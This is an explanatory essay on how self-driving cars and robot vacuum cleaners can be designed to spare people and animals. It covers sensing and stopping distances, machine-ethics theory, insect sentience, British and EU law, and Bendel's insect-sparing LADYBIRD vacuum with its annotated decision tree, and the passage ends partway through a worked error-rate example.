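# Teaching self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners not to harm people and animals

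## How a machine comes to spare or harm a living thing

Self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners move without a human steering them, and both can injure or kill living things in their path. A self-driving car is a car whose software does all the driving wherever it is allowed to operate; one that carries paying passengers is called a robotaxi. A robot vacuum cleaner is a small wheeled machine that cleans floors by itself. To teach these machines not to harm people and animals, including insects, engineers choose the sensors, train software to recognise living things, write rules for how the machine responds to them, and limit its speed so that it can stop.

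Most people agree that a car must not run over a child or a cat, but fewer have thought about what happens to a ladybird on the living-room floor. In describing *LADYBIRD*, his design for a robot vacuum cleaner that would spare insects, Bendel (2017) pointed out that ordinary models suck up spiders and beetles along with fluff and breadcrumbs. A cat, though in danger from cars on the street, is far too big for a vacuum cleaner to suck in, but a ladybird is small enough.

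### Five steps

Suppose a ladybird is crossing a kitchen floor in front of a robot vacuum cleaner, and a cat is crossing a street in front of a robotaxi. To spare the animal, each machine has to sense that something is there, classify it, predict where it will go, choose a movement, and act. In some newer designs, one neural network (a program that learns from examples) does several of these jobs at once, but treating them as separate steps still helps people work out why an animal died.

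Self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners sense the world very differently. The newest equipment from the robotaxi company Waymo has 13 cameras, 6 radar units, 4 lidars and a set of microphones, and according to Waymo (2024) it covers the surroundings out to 500 metres, day and night. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, so it works in the dark. Radar measures distance and speed in rain and snow. According to Waymo (2026), some of the lidars are short-range units for places where centimetres matter, such as beside pedestrians and opening car doors. The first vehicle with this equipment is the Ojai, a robotaxi that the company introduced to riders in *Welcoming riders in the Ojai* (2026).

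A basic robot vacuum cleaner has almost none of this. The Create 3, a teaching robot, is a fair example because it shares its core with the Roomba i3 vacuum cleaners, according to *iRobot Launches Create 3 Educational Robot Platform with Python 3*. iRobot's *Create 3 Educational Robot* lists two bumper zones, two counters of wheel turns, four infrared sensors that look for drops, seven more that look for obstacles, and a downward-facing sensor that tracks the robot's movement over the floor. None of these can tell a beetle from a crumb. More expensive machines have cameras and 3D sensors, but according to the small print of Roborock's *Saros 20*, the smallest object that this 2026 flagship can detect and avoid is 2 cm wide and 2 cm tall. A common ladybird is less than 1 cm long, so even this machine would fail to detect most ladybirds.

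If the sensors detect something, the software has to classify it. Bendel's example of a lookalike is a piece of pizza, which can be red with spots, like a ladybird. For the robotaxi, a lookalike might be a plastic bag blowing about at cat height. The car's software can treat any solid lump in the road as an obstacle, even if it has misclassified it. A robot vacuum cleaner can't do the same with small things on the floor, because its job is to pick them up.

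Prediction matters much more with a cat than with a ladybird, which walks slowly and seldom takes off. A cat may sit at the kerb for a minute and then bolt, or get halfway across the road and turn back. It may also walk under a stationary car, where the roof sensors can't detect it. If the software then removes the cat from its model of the scene, it will predict an empty road. KitKat, a cat that a Waymo robotaxi killed in San Francisco in 2025, had walked under the car while it was stationary.

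The planner is the software that chooses the machine's next movement. A vacuum cleaner's planner could stop, go round, alert the owner or carry on, while a car's could brake, swerve or drive on. If the planner gives no weight to avoiding cats, the machine can run over one that the rest of the system has correctly recognised. Harm can also happen when the machine carries out the planner's choice. A vacuum cleaner that stops its wheels but not its brush may still sweep in a ladybird, and a car may slide on a wet road.

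If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the chances that each step goes right, given that the earlier ones did, then the chance that the machine spares the animal by design and not by luck is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅. When each step succeeds 99% of the time, the product is about 95%. If sensing alone drops to 50%, the product falls to 48%, and improving the other four steps can't raise it above 50%. A designer can sometimes do better by removing a step than by perfecting it. For example, a car that brakes for every solid object above a certain size doesn't need to tell a cat from a dog.

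### Stopping distance and other physical differences

How early all this must happen depends on how far the machine travels before it comes to rest:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the time from when the animal comes into view to when braking starts, and *a* is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the machine travels at speed *v* before its software applies the brakes. The second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

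In this calculation, the vacuum cleaner moves at 0.3 metres per second and decelerates at 1 m/s². Its reaction time is 0.1 seconds, which matches what Dreame, another maker, advertises for steering around tiny and moving objects. The car reacts in half a second and decelerates at 7 m/s², a hard stop on dry asphalt. Both values for the car are assumptions.

| Machine and speed | Before braking | Braking | Total |
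|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner, 0.3 m/s | 3 cm | 4.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Car, 5 mph | 1.1 m | 0.4 m | 1.5 m |
| Car, 25 mph | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | 14.5 m |
| Car, 35 mph | 7.8 m | 17.5 m | 25.3 m |
| Car, 65 mph | 14.5 m | 60.3 m | 74.8 m |

The vacuum cleaner's figures are close to those of a real machine. iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* gives a default speed limit of 0.306 m/s, although the motors can reach 0.460 m/s, because at higher speeds the robot may not stop in time at the top of a staircase. Its acceleration limit is 0.9 m/s². If the same limit applies to braking, the total stopping distance is just over 8 cm.

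At these distances, the ladybird fills more of the vacuum cleaner's view than the cat does of the car's. An insect 7 mm long spans about 5 degrees of the field of view from 7.5 cm away, while a cat 25 cm tall spans about 1 degree from 14.5 metres. This suggests that the difficulty lies less in seeing the ladybird than in telling it from crumbs of the same size. The vacuum cleaner's maker also had little reason to look for insects and a good reason not to make the machine stop for every speck.

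The difficulty for a car is stopping in time when an animal appears at close range. A sensor range of 500 metres is ample even on a freeway, as long as the cat is in view. But if a cat steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, a car doing 25 mph with a half-second reaction time will still be moving at about 18 mph when it reaches the cat. At 20 mph, with the same reaction time and brakes, it would have slowed to under 4 mph. Much of what a car can do to protect a hidden cat it has to do beforehand, by driving slowly past the van.

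The two machines also differ in mass. The Saros 20 weighs 5.05 kg, and at 0.3 m/s it carries about a quarter of a joule of kinetic energy, which a cat would barely notice. A two-tonne car at 25 mph carries about 125,000 joules, roughly half a million times as much. The vacuum cleaner does its damage with its brush and suction, while the car does so by hitting things and rolling over them. Computing power differs too. Waymo designs its own chips to process sensor data, whereas the price and battery of a household appliance limit the computing power of a vacuum cleaner.

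A robot vacuum cleaner can stop suddenly for a beetle without endangering anyone, but a car that stops suddenly for a cat may be hit by a lorry behind it. The vacuum cleaner also works in its buyers' home, where Bendel argued that the residents' own morality is enough, so buyers could choose an animal-friendly model much as they choose organic food. That seems right for ladybirds, but it does not apply to a public street, where the people and animals at risk had no say in the purchase.

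### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how engineers can build machines that act on moral rules. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguished it from computer ethics, which is mostly about what people do with their computers. They also set aside the question of whether a machine can be truly moral. They wrote that an autonomous machine that does harm without registering it is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but it can still hurt whoever is in the way. To limit harm, the system has to register the possible harmful consequences of its actions and select its actions accordingly.

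In 2006, the philosopher James Moor proposed a way to sort machines that helps clarify how far their treatment of living things must depend on moral rules inside them. In his restatement, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), an "ethical impact agent" is any machine whose actions have good or bad effects, intended or not. An "implicit ethical agent" has safety built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or an aircraft alarm that warns of the ground. An "explicit ethical agent" holds general principles and can interpret them to fit different situations, including those where the principles conflict. A "full ethical agent" also has consciousness and free will, as a normal adult does.

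An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner is an impact agent in relation to ladybirds, but the Create 3 behaves like an implicit agent in relation to staircases. Its drop sensors are all at the front, so by default the software lets it reverse only briefly, and only after it has driven forward over the same sort of ground. This limit keeps the robot from falling downstairs, although nothing in the machine represents the idea that falling is bad.

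Moor thought that if we stopped at implicit agents, we would be "content with too little", but there is a respectable case for stopping there. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of *Moral Machines*, a 2009 book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, objected that the field's interest in autonomous moral machines distracts from more mundane remedies, such as keeping robots apart from people or having a person step in. The reviewer's example is the lift, a driverless vehicle that never has to choose whom to hit because its shaft keeps people out of its way. Many engineers likewise hold that a robot in difficulty should stop and wait for help.

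Low speeds, good brakes and a fixed rule to stop for solid objects can do much to keep a self-driving car from hitting a cat. It is harder to see how such built-in measures could protect a ladybird from a robot vacuum cleaner. A grille fine enough to keep out beetles would also keep out crumbs, so the software has to tell them apart. A machine designed to stop when it is in difficulty must also be able to detect the difficulty.

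Wallach and Allen made a different distinction, based on where the good behaviour comes from. As Wallach explained in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), a top-down approach starts from rules, standards or theories that people have written in advance. In a bottom-up approach, the machine tries out courses of action and learns from being rewarded for the praiseworthy ones. Learning from labelled examples is also bottom-up. Wallach saw limits to both approaches. Even a few simple rules can conflict, as when two people give a robot contradictory orders, and working out which action does the most good would take enormous knowledge of the world. The learning methods of 2009 fell well short of a small child's ability to learn.

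The second of those complaints holds up less well today than the first. Learning is now the usual way to get a machine to recognise a cat, since nobody can write rules for what a cat looks like to a camera. But a machine that learns from examples also picks up the habits of whoever supplied them, so a car trained only on recordings of human drivers would treat hedgehogs as those drivers do. The case against written rules is also weaker when the job is narrow. The book judged top-down theories unworkable for real-time decisions, and its reviewer replied by citing a 2007 program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, which applied one traditional moral principle to runaway-trolley cases and could show the reasoning behind its answers. For both cars and vacuum cleaners, it is sensible to let software learn what a cat or a ladybird looks like and have people write down what should happen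 when one turns up.

### Why "do not harm" is not yet an instruction

A rule against causing harm is hard to write down. Allen and colleagues observed that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but "there's no clear task specification for moral behavior". They compared "Obey posted speed limits", which a programmer can implement quickly, with "Never cause harm to a human being", which leaves the programmer to decide nearly everything.

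The rule "do not harm" is unclear about which creatures it covers. Dust mites are animals, and a vacuum cleaner cannot clean a carpet without harming some of them. A car also cannot drive on a summer evening without hitting insects.

It also leaves harm undefined. Death and injury presumably count, but fright is less clear. The Saros 20 pauses its main brush near pets to avoid startling them, while Bendel suggested that a robot might scare small animals away on purpose, for their own good. It is also unclear whether failing to help is a kind of harm. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and Moor noted that robots that followed this law strictly might have to roam the world preventing accidents. If the law were extended to animals, a robot vacuum cleaner would have to protect a ladybird from a cat.

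Last, it does not specify how much may be given up to spare the creature. Allen and colleagues separated hard constraints, which the machine must never violate, from soft ones, which may give way to other goals. "Never risk harming an animal" would forbid all driving if it were a hard constraint, because every moving car poses some risk. If it is a soft constraint, designers must decide how much floor a vacuum may leave unswept to spare a beetle, how sharply a car may brake for a cat, and how much added danger to the passengers or the driver behind is acceptable.

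An instruction would have to settle all of this before a programmer could use it. The vacuum cleaner might be told to stop its wheels and brush and message the owner if an object in its path is more likely than not to be a live beetle. The car might be told to brake for any animal the size of a cat or larger, as hard as the distance to the vehicle behind allows, and to stay in its lane. Someone could object to every part of both instructions, including the choice of animals.

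## Which creatures a machine should be told to spare

Which animals a machine should be told to spare depends on why people want to spare them. People give at least five reasons: the animal can suffer, someone owns or loves it, it is useful, wildlife law protects it, and hitting it would endanger people. Two or three of these apply to a pet cat at once, so it is easy to overlook that they are separate.

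### Five grounds and six animals

The table applies each ground to six animals, taking Britain as the setting.

| | Can it suffer? | Does someone own or love it? | Is it useful? | Does wildlife law protect it? | Would hitting it endanger people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, as a mouser | No | Seldom, unless the car swerves |
| Deer | Yes | Rarely | Little, except as venison | Partly: the law limits how and when people may kill it | Yes |
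| Toad | Probably | No | Yes, it eats slugs | Natterjack toads fully, common toads only against sale | No |
| Ladybird | Perhaps | No owner, but many people like it | Yes, it eats aphids | No | No |
| Spider | Perhaps | Seldom, and many people dislike it | Yes, it eats flies | A few rare species | No |
| Clothes moth | Perhaps | No | No, its larvae eat wool | No | No |

Each column gives a different list of creatures to spare. Only the deer qualifies on danger to people, and few besides the cat qualify on ownership. Wildlife law covers deer, some toads and a few spiders, but not the cat. The toad, the ladybird and the spider qualify on usefulness. The clothes moth's only possible claim is that it may be able to suffer, and that claim is as strong as the ladybird's.

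Combining the five grounds doesn't settle which animals a machine should spare. A machine that spares any animal meeting at least one ground would spare all six, except possibly the moth, while one that requires all five grounds would spare none of them.

The grounds also differ in how firmly they protect an animal. Ownership protects a lizard that has escaped from its terrarium, one of the cases Bendel had in mind for the living room, but not a stray cat. Usefulness can lapse, and Bendel accepted that people have to act against even ladybirds when they arrive in plagues. Wildlife law mostly protects populations, so one dead toad matters more if it belongs to a rarer species such as the natterjack. If a car brakes for animals only to protect its passengers, it will brake as hard for a fallen tree as for a deer, and it won't brake for a toad.

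In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Animals*, Bendel (2014) used most of these grounds to argue that car makers should design for animals as well as people. He cited estimates that billions of animals die on the world's roads each year, including about a million a day in the United States. He wrote that nobody wants to run over a hedgehog, and that a collision with a deer can be serious for the driver too. He wanted emergency braking systems to tell one species from another, so that the car's response could depend on whether an animal can suffer, whether it is healthy or sick, and whether its species is endangered or vital to others. He gave less weight to an animal's size than to its capacity to suffer. He doubted that species have rights, but pointed out that most animals depend on others of their kind.

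Some of this detail seems more than a car could use. Whether a deer is ill makes little difference in the half-second before the car brakes. Bendel conceded that very complex concepts could put everyone on the road at risk. Each extra category is also one more that the software can get wrong. The crude rule of braking for anything at least as big as a cat would already cover foxes and deer.

It would not cover toads, but Bendel told Digital Trends, in *Swiss researcher offers blueprints for animal-friendly autonomous machines*, that cars that brake for toads and hedgehogs would be important to him. He also suggested that self-driving cars avoid certain areas at certain times of day. This may suit toads better, since cars could keep off the roads beside breeding ponds on wet spring nights. He proposed, too, that cars read animal-crossing signs and alert other cars to animals at the roadside.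 He left out insects and snails because cars could not recognise them, not because of a judgement about what they are owed.

### The case for counting animals

The philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Tse Yip Fai argue that people who build AI owe animals consideration for the animals' own sake, not just because buyers like them. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (2023), they reviewed 77 university courses on AI or computer ethics and found that none discussed animals. Seven of more than 200 papers and books did, as did one of 72 statements of AI ethics principles, from the Serbian government. Writers mentioned the welfare of hypothetical conscious machines far more often. Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, likewise found that scholarship on AI ethics "has largely ignored animals", and named Singer and Bendel among the exceptions.

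These counts measure what ethicists wrote about, and engineers may have done better. A company that makes robot vacuum cleaners has good commercial reasons to think about cats, even if textbooks leave them out. It has far less reason to think about animals that nobody owns, which are the ones Singer and Tse's argument would add.

In its abstract, *AI Ethics* starts its argument from the fact that animals are sentient (able to have feelings such as pain and pleasure) and that AI affects them. Singer has long held that similar interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species, and he uses the word "speciesism" for discounting an interest because of the species of the creature that has it. Equal consideration doesn't require equal treatment, because creatures have different interests. A commuter has an interest in getting to work on time that a toad lacks, and may lose far more by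 dying. But if being crushed hurts a toad, that pain counts as much as the same pain in a cat, even if the cat is someone's pet.

Following this strictly would demand a lot of a car. Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates, summarizes the paper in *Bringing Animals Into AI Ethics*, which lists limits that Singer and Tse acknowledge. A self-driving car may be unable to sense small animals, and equipment that could sense them might make the car cumbersome or hard to sell. Passengers might also refuse to use cars that avoid every road across a crab migration route. Rangers on Christmas Island do close roads for migrating red crabs every year, and people will put up with a detour for small animals if someone in authority asks them to and the reason is plain.

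When a product harms people, they can report it, and the maker can correct the design. Animals can't, so the maker may never learn of their injuries unless a human notices them. A cat's owner may report an injury, but anyone is unlikely to report a dead toad, or a ladybird swallowed by a robot vacuum cleaner, which leaves no sign outside the dust bin. Faunalytics reports that, for this reason, Singer and Tse want developers to consult experts on animal welfare and behaviour.

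### Whether insects can suffer

Scientists have not settled whether the ladybird and the moth can feel pain, and much of the case for sparing them depends on the answer. In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch, of the London School of Economics, led a review for the British government of the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives. His team used eight criteria, four of which concern the nervous system. These are whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, brain regions that combine information from different senses, connections between those receptors and regions, and responses that painkillers or anaesthetics can change. The rest concern behaviour, such as tending a wound, learning to avoid harm in ways that go beyond reflex, and giving up some safety for a large enough reward. No single criterion proves that an animal feels pain, but the case is stronger the more of them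 it meets.

In 2022 Matilda Gibbons, Birch and others applied the same criteria to insects. Adult flies and cockroaches met six of the eight, which the reviewers called strong evidence of pain. Adult moths and butterflies met fewer, though still enough for "substantial" evidence. Beetles, which include ladybirds, scored lowest. The review found no good evidence that any insect clearly fails a criterion, so a low score mostly reflects a lack of experiments. The current evidence for pain is still stronger for moths than for ladybirds, although most households treat ladybirds better.

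Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees a choice between feeders heated to an unpleasant 55 °C and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the hot feeders when both kinds held equally sweet sugar water, but chose the hot ones more often when the unheated feeders held much weaker sugar water. They relied on colours they had learned to associate with each feeder, so the decision involved the brain and wasn't just a reflex in the leg.

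Sceptics reply that weighing one thing against another does not require feeling. A robot vacuum cleaner stops cleaning to recharge when its battery runs low, and nobody thinks it feels hunger. The biologist Shelley Adamo has argued that insects' small brains could produce such behaviour without any experience of pain, and that natural selection would have been unlikely to favour the extra circuitry that pain requires. Craig Eisemann and colleagues noted in 1984 that insects often keep walking with full force on a crushed leg and keep feeding while a predator eats them. This is hard to reconcile with pain like ours, but insects might still feel a different sort of pain, or pain from some injuries and not others.

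In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers, with Birch among the organisers, launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. It says there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It also says that ignoring this possibility is irresponsible when a decision affects the animal. Hundreds of researchers have signed it. Their signatures show that the idea is respectable, but they add no new experimental evidence, and "realistic possibility" is a deliberately low standard. The toad and the ladybird both meet it. The declaration doesn't name spiders, which are not insects.

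A designer can act sensibly without waiting for an answer. Let *p* be the chance that the creature can suffer, *h* the harm to it if it can, and *c* the cost of sparing it. Sparing it is worthwhile when

*p* × *h* > *c*

Sparing a ladybird on the kitchen floor only leaves a patch of tiles unswept, so *c* is small and even a small *p* may be enough. For a clothes moth, *p* and *h* are about the same, but *c* includes damage to jumpers. This gives a householder a reason to treat the two differently without believing that a pretty insect feels more than a drab one. For a car to spare insects, people would have to give up driving on summer evenings, and few would accept so large a *c* on present evidence.

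Birch prefers not to rely on calculations of this kind, partly because nobody knows the values of *p* and *h*. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he proposed asking whether a precaution is proportionate, meaning that it is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with what we do elsewhere. For example, it would be consistent for a vacuum cleaner to stop for ladybirds in a house where people carry them out to the garden, but not for clothes moths in a house full of moth traps.

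### Lists that the law already contains

Legislators have long decided which animals count, though seldom with machines in mind. Section 170 of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 defines "animal" as "horse, cattle, ass, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog". A driver who injures one of these must stop and give their details to anyone with good reason to ask for them, or else report the accident to the police within 24 hours. The duty doesn't cover cats, deer or toads, and section 170 doesn't require drivers to avoid hitting the listed animals. It groups them with vehicles and "any other property", which suggests that it is mainly meant to address the owner's loss.

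The UK Parliament petition *Legislate to require drivers to report collisions with cats* gathered 189,192 signatures in 2026. In its reply on the petition's page, the government explained that section 170 covers its eight animals because of their "status as working animals rather than as domestic pets", although the section also covers pet dogs. The government also argued that cats are small and often active at dawn or dusk, so many drivers wouldn't know they had hit one and prosecution would be difficult. This argument is weaker for a self-driving car, because its sensor records might show what it hit if the sensors detected the cat.

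On 18 May Lilian Greenwood said for the Department for Transport that there were still no plans to amend section 170 (Parallel Parliament, *Roads*, 2026). MPs debated the petition on 26 October, and the Edinburgh MP Scott Arthur urged ministers to review the law (Arthur, *My Week In Parliament*, 2026).

Many drivers don't know which animals the law covers. The AA's *Reporting animal collisions 2025* (2025) reports a poll of 13,481 members of the British motoring organisation. Of these, 76% correctly chose the dog and only 54% the goat, while 49% wrongly chose the deer, 44% the llama, 25% the cat and 4% the toad. Members were asked what the law covers, not what it should cover, so the results don't show that people care more about llamas than cats. They may have guessed that the law covers large animals or farm animals.

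A different British law, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, is based on animals' capacity to suffer. Section 5 covers all vertebrates other than humans, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs. That includes cats, deer and toads but not ladybirds, spiders or moths. The Act set up a committee to help Parliament hold ministers to account for how their policies affect animals, but it imposes no duties on drivers or makers of vacuum cleaners. A minister can add other invertebrates, including insects, by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approve.

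The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, updated in April 2026, compares ten British laws and finds that they define animals differently. The Zoo Licensing Act 1981 includes insects, and the rules on veterinary medicines include bees. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it an offence to cause an animal unnecessary suffering, covers only vertebrates and excludes those living free in the wild. The committee considers the discrepancies "unjustifiable on scientific grounds" and wants Parliament to apply the definition in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 to all of these laws. It also notes that discussion of sentience in some insects and arachnids is growing, and recommends a clear process for reviewing the evidence.

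Laws with different purposes can reasonably list different animals. A duty to report a collision is more useful when the animal has an owner to inform, which explains why section 170 omits wild deer, though not why it omits cats. The committee's complaint is much stronger against laws meant to prevent suffering, because a crab's capacity for pain is the same under every statute. An engineer who borrows a legal list should therefore check what it was for, since a car that spared only the animals in section 170 would not brake for a cat.

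European Union (EU) machinery law applies more directly to product design. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery to protect people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals and property. The EU counts farm animals as domestic for this purpose. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended it in July 2026 to align it with the EU's AI Act.

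Cars and many household appliances come under separate EU rules, so the machinery regulation should not be read as binding on makers of self-driving cars or robot vacuums. Its wording is still a useful example. "Domestic animals" covers cats and cows but not deer, toads or ladybirds, and "where appropriate" leaves others to decide when even domestic animals must be considered.

### Who should choose the list

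At present, makers mostly choose which creatures their machines spare when they decide which sensors and software to build in. They know best what their machines can recognise, and Bendel hoped in 2014 that cars that protect animals might one day sell better than cars that treat them as obstacles. But makers answer to their customers, so they may neglect animals that customers care less about, such as toads.

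Bendel would let the owner decide which creatures a robot vacuum cleaner spares. He argued that a robot at home only does what its owner would have done, in reply to critics who object that a moral machine would need a single ethics on which the whole world agrees. Some people use the vacuum cleaner to suck up spiders on purpose, and a version of LADYBIRD, his insect-sparing design, could make an exception for spiders. He admitted that this would contradict the animal-friendly approach.

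That admission points to the main objection. If a spider can suffer, it suffers as much in the home of someone who hates spiders as in the home of someone who likes them, so its claim to be spared doesn't depend on the owner. The law already accepts this for cats, since owners may not torment their own cat, even at home. *AI Alignment*, a later paper by Singer, Tse and co-authors, similarly argues that efforts to align AI systems with human intentions, preferences or values largely disregard animals. A vacuum cleaner could follow its owner's wishes perfectly and still harm the spiders in the house.

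The best defence of Bendel's position accepts that the spider may have a claim. It is still uncertain whether spiders and insects can suffer, and reasonable people disagree about whether householders should kill them. The law lets householders kill most of them by hand, so it would be odd to forbid a machine to do the same. A compulsory rule might also backfire if people who dislike spiders bought an older model instead. This defence is convincing only for creatures whose capacity to suffer is in real doubt, and only while that doubt lasts. It gives an owner no authority over a cat or an escaped lizard, and it would also weaken if better evidence on insects led Parliament to extend the 2022 Act.

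A person who kills a spider has at least noticed it, whereas a robot vacuum may kill insects every day in the home of someone who would have carried each one outside. Most buyers never change the factory settings, so the default matters more than the other options available. If the robot can recognise ladybirds, the sensible default is to spare them and let the owner opt out, because the owner can easily clean a missed patch of floor later, but killing a ladybird is irreversible.

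On public streets, where a car's owner can't decide for everyone, legislators can set rules for every maker at once and protect animals whose interests no customer represents, but they are slow. In its reply to the cat petition, the government pointed out that adding an animal to section 170 would take a new Act of Parliament, whereas adding one to the Sentience Act takes only regulations. It would be better if a list for cars could also be changed by regulations, because sensors and the science of sentience are changing quickly.

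The public could also have a more direct say. The Moral Machine project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected people's judgements about whom a self-driving car should save, but Digital Trends noted that the scenarios were almost exclusively about human well-being. Polls would also favour popular animals and give the animals themselves no say. Faunalytics reports that Singer and Tse have a related worry that an AI system that learns from human approval will probably be rewarded for speciesist behaviour. Birch proposes convening panels of ordinary citizens, having experts explain the evidence to them, and asking them which precautions are proportionate. Such a panel could draw up the list for public roads, and legislators could make it binding. At home, owners could still tell the vacuum cleaner which animals to spare, for example lizards but not moths.

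## LADYBIRD, a robot vacuum cleaner designed to spare insects

LADYBIRD began in 2014 as a design study by Oliver Bendel, a professor at the FHNW School of Business in Switzerland, that roughly outlined how an insect-sparing robot vacuum cleaner might look and what it would do. In 2015 he modelled the robot's behaviour as an annotated decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions leading to an action, with the reasons written beside the questions. In January 2017 he advertised a project in which students would choose the sensors, improve the tree and build a prototype for researchers and companies to develop further. His conference paper of that year describes this plan rather than a finished robot.

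In *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt*, a chapter in a German handbook of machine ethics, Bendel (2019) reports that three business informatics students built a small mobile robot from prefabricated modules, adapted the decision tree and wrote its rules in Java. The robot could recognise ladybirds, or objects like them, and interrupted its work when one was present.

A later review by Bendel, *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation* (2022), calls the result primitive. The robot relied on a colour sensor alone, because the students had too little time and experience to add motion sensors, size measurement or image recognition. It recognised an "abstracted" ladybird, a simplified stand-in for the insect, and responded by stopping in front of it and sounding an alarm. The students chose a woman's cry as the alarm, and Bendel never learned why.

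Other accounts make the project sound more advanced. *Toward animal-friendly robots* (2018), a press release from the publisher De Gruyter, counts a self-driving car among the prototypes from Bendel's university, although his review describes the car as purely conceptual. According to the press release, the vacuum cleaner also waits until the insect has moved on, but a robot with one colour sensor could at most wait until it no longer detected red.

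Bendel wanted to show that people can build moral rules into a simple machine, and he concedes in the review that ladybirds on living-room floors are not a pressing problem. At one event, an audience member called ladybirds little monsters that overrun and destroy the world. Bendel accepts that some species threaten plants and other animals, but replies that LADYBIRD is about the principle. He is still working on the subject. According to Robophilosophy's *More and More Animal-Friendly Machines* (2026), he presented a paper in Dublin in August 2026 on designing machines that enter animals' habitats.

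### Telling a ladybird from a piece of pizza

Bendel's 2017 plan was more ambitious than the prototype and included three checks. A colour sensor would detect red, reddish or yellowish objects. Pattern recognition would then look for the spots on the wing cases and, if possible, measure their size and the distances between them. Finally, image recognition would analyse the whole object to identify the animal or even the species, as some phone apps could already do.

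A spotted piece of pizza, Bendel's own example, would pass the first two checks, even though the robot should normally remove it. He therefore wanted the robot to take a final look at the whole object, which he thought would also keep it from needlessly bothering cats and dogs. People would benefit too, since a vacuum cleaner that can identify what it is about to suck in could also spare a dropped ring or coin.

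The colour check can also miss ladybirds. Some are black with red spots, and one lying on its back shows a dark underside. If the robot stops only for objects that pass all three checks, it will kill every ladybird of an unusual colour. It would be safer to treat colour and spots as evidence that raises or lowers the probability that an object is a ladybird, and to give the most weight to the whole image. Engineers today would probably train a single neural network on pictures of insects and crumbs and let it learn the useful features. They would need pictures taken from a few centimetres above the floor, because a ladybird looks quite different from there than it does from overhead.

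The prototype had only the weakest of the three checks. It could illustrate how a robot might respond to a ladybird, but it could not show that a robot can find one among the things people drop on floors. Bendel had written in 2017 that such a machine was readily possible, given the right sensors and analysis programs. That was too optimistic, because most of the difficulty is in those sensors and programs.

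### The annotated decision tree

The tree applies while the robot is vacuuming. Its main branch has three questions:

1. Is there anything in the robot's path? If not, it carries on cleaning.
2. Is it an animal? If not, the robot goes on to questions about other kinds of object.
3. Is the animal small enough for the robot to suck in? If not, as with a cat, the robot doesn't need to switch off. If so, as with a ladybird, it stops at once.

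In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016), Bendel explained how to build such a tree. The designer first chooses the machine and the task the tree is for, then decides what the tree should achieve, such as preventing deaths or preventing injuries as well. Next, the designer lists the endpoints, which are the actions the machine can take, and only then writes the questions that lead to them. Bendel thought 10 to 20 questions were manageable. Each should be unambiguous, and the machine should be able to answer it with the equipment it has.

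By that last standard, the prototype could not have used Bendel's original tree, because a colour sensor can't tell whether an object is an animal or how big it is. The students adapted the tree, and with this equipment their Java code had to depend on a question about colour.

Each question has at least one written reason. Bendel requires moral reasons and allows others, such as economic efficiency and operational safety. He suggests numbering the reasons and ranking them by priority. The robot does not use these notes, so their value is to the people who build, sell, buy or modify it.

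One branch lets the robot carry on when it meets a cat, because a cat can't fit through the suction opening. A programmer who saw only the code might conclude that the designer cared less about cats than about ladybirds. If the reason is written beside the question, a colleague who designs a wider opening will know that the branch needs another look. The colleague may also notice that the reason overlooks the cat's tail, which could get caught in the brush.

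The notes also let people disagree about specific points. For example, an owner who hates spiders can find the line that protects spiders and the reason for it. Bendel suggested printing the reasons in the manual. He called his own moral assumptions crude and simple, and didn't claim that they were especially sound or widely shared.

Bendel himself lists several weaknesses of the method. Designers may choose an action because it is technically possible rather than because it is right, or may have only a layman's grasp of ethics. A list of measurable facts also leaves out empathy. Many people would rather drive over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten, and no measurement of size or rarity explains why. He also sees an advantage in this, because a rule based on such facts can protect animals that are ugly but rare or ecologically important.

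He also asked what happens when the moral part of the software conflicts with the part that runs the machine. This could easily happen in a vacuum cleaner. If the cleaning software classifies a ladybird as dirt and steers towards it, the tree has to be able to overrule that software. He also worried that measurements may be uncertain, which is a more serious problem because every question in the tree has to be answered yes or no.

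### Error rates and the choice of a threshold

In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 objects in the robot's path is a ladybird. The detector recognises 95% of ladybirds and wrongly flags 2% of other objects, which sounds quite good.

Out of 100,000 objects, 100 are ladybirds. The robot stops for 95 of them and sucks in the other 5. It also stops for 2% of the remaining 99,900 objects, which adds 1,998 false alarms. It therefore makes 2,093 stops, of which only 95, or about 4.5%, are for a ladybird. In the notation of probability theory:

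P(ladybird | stop) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

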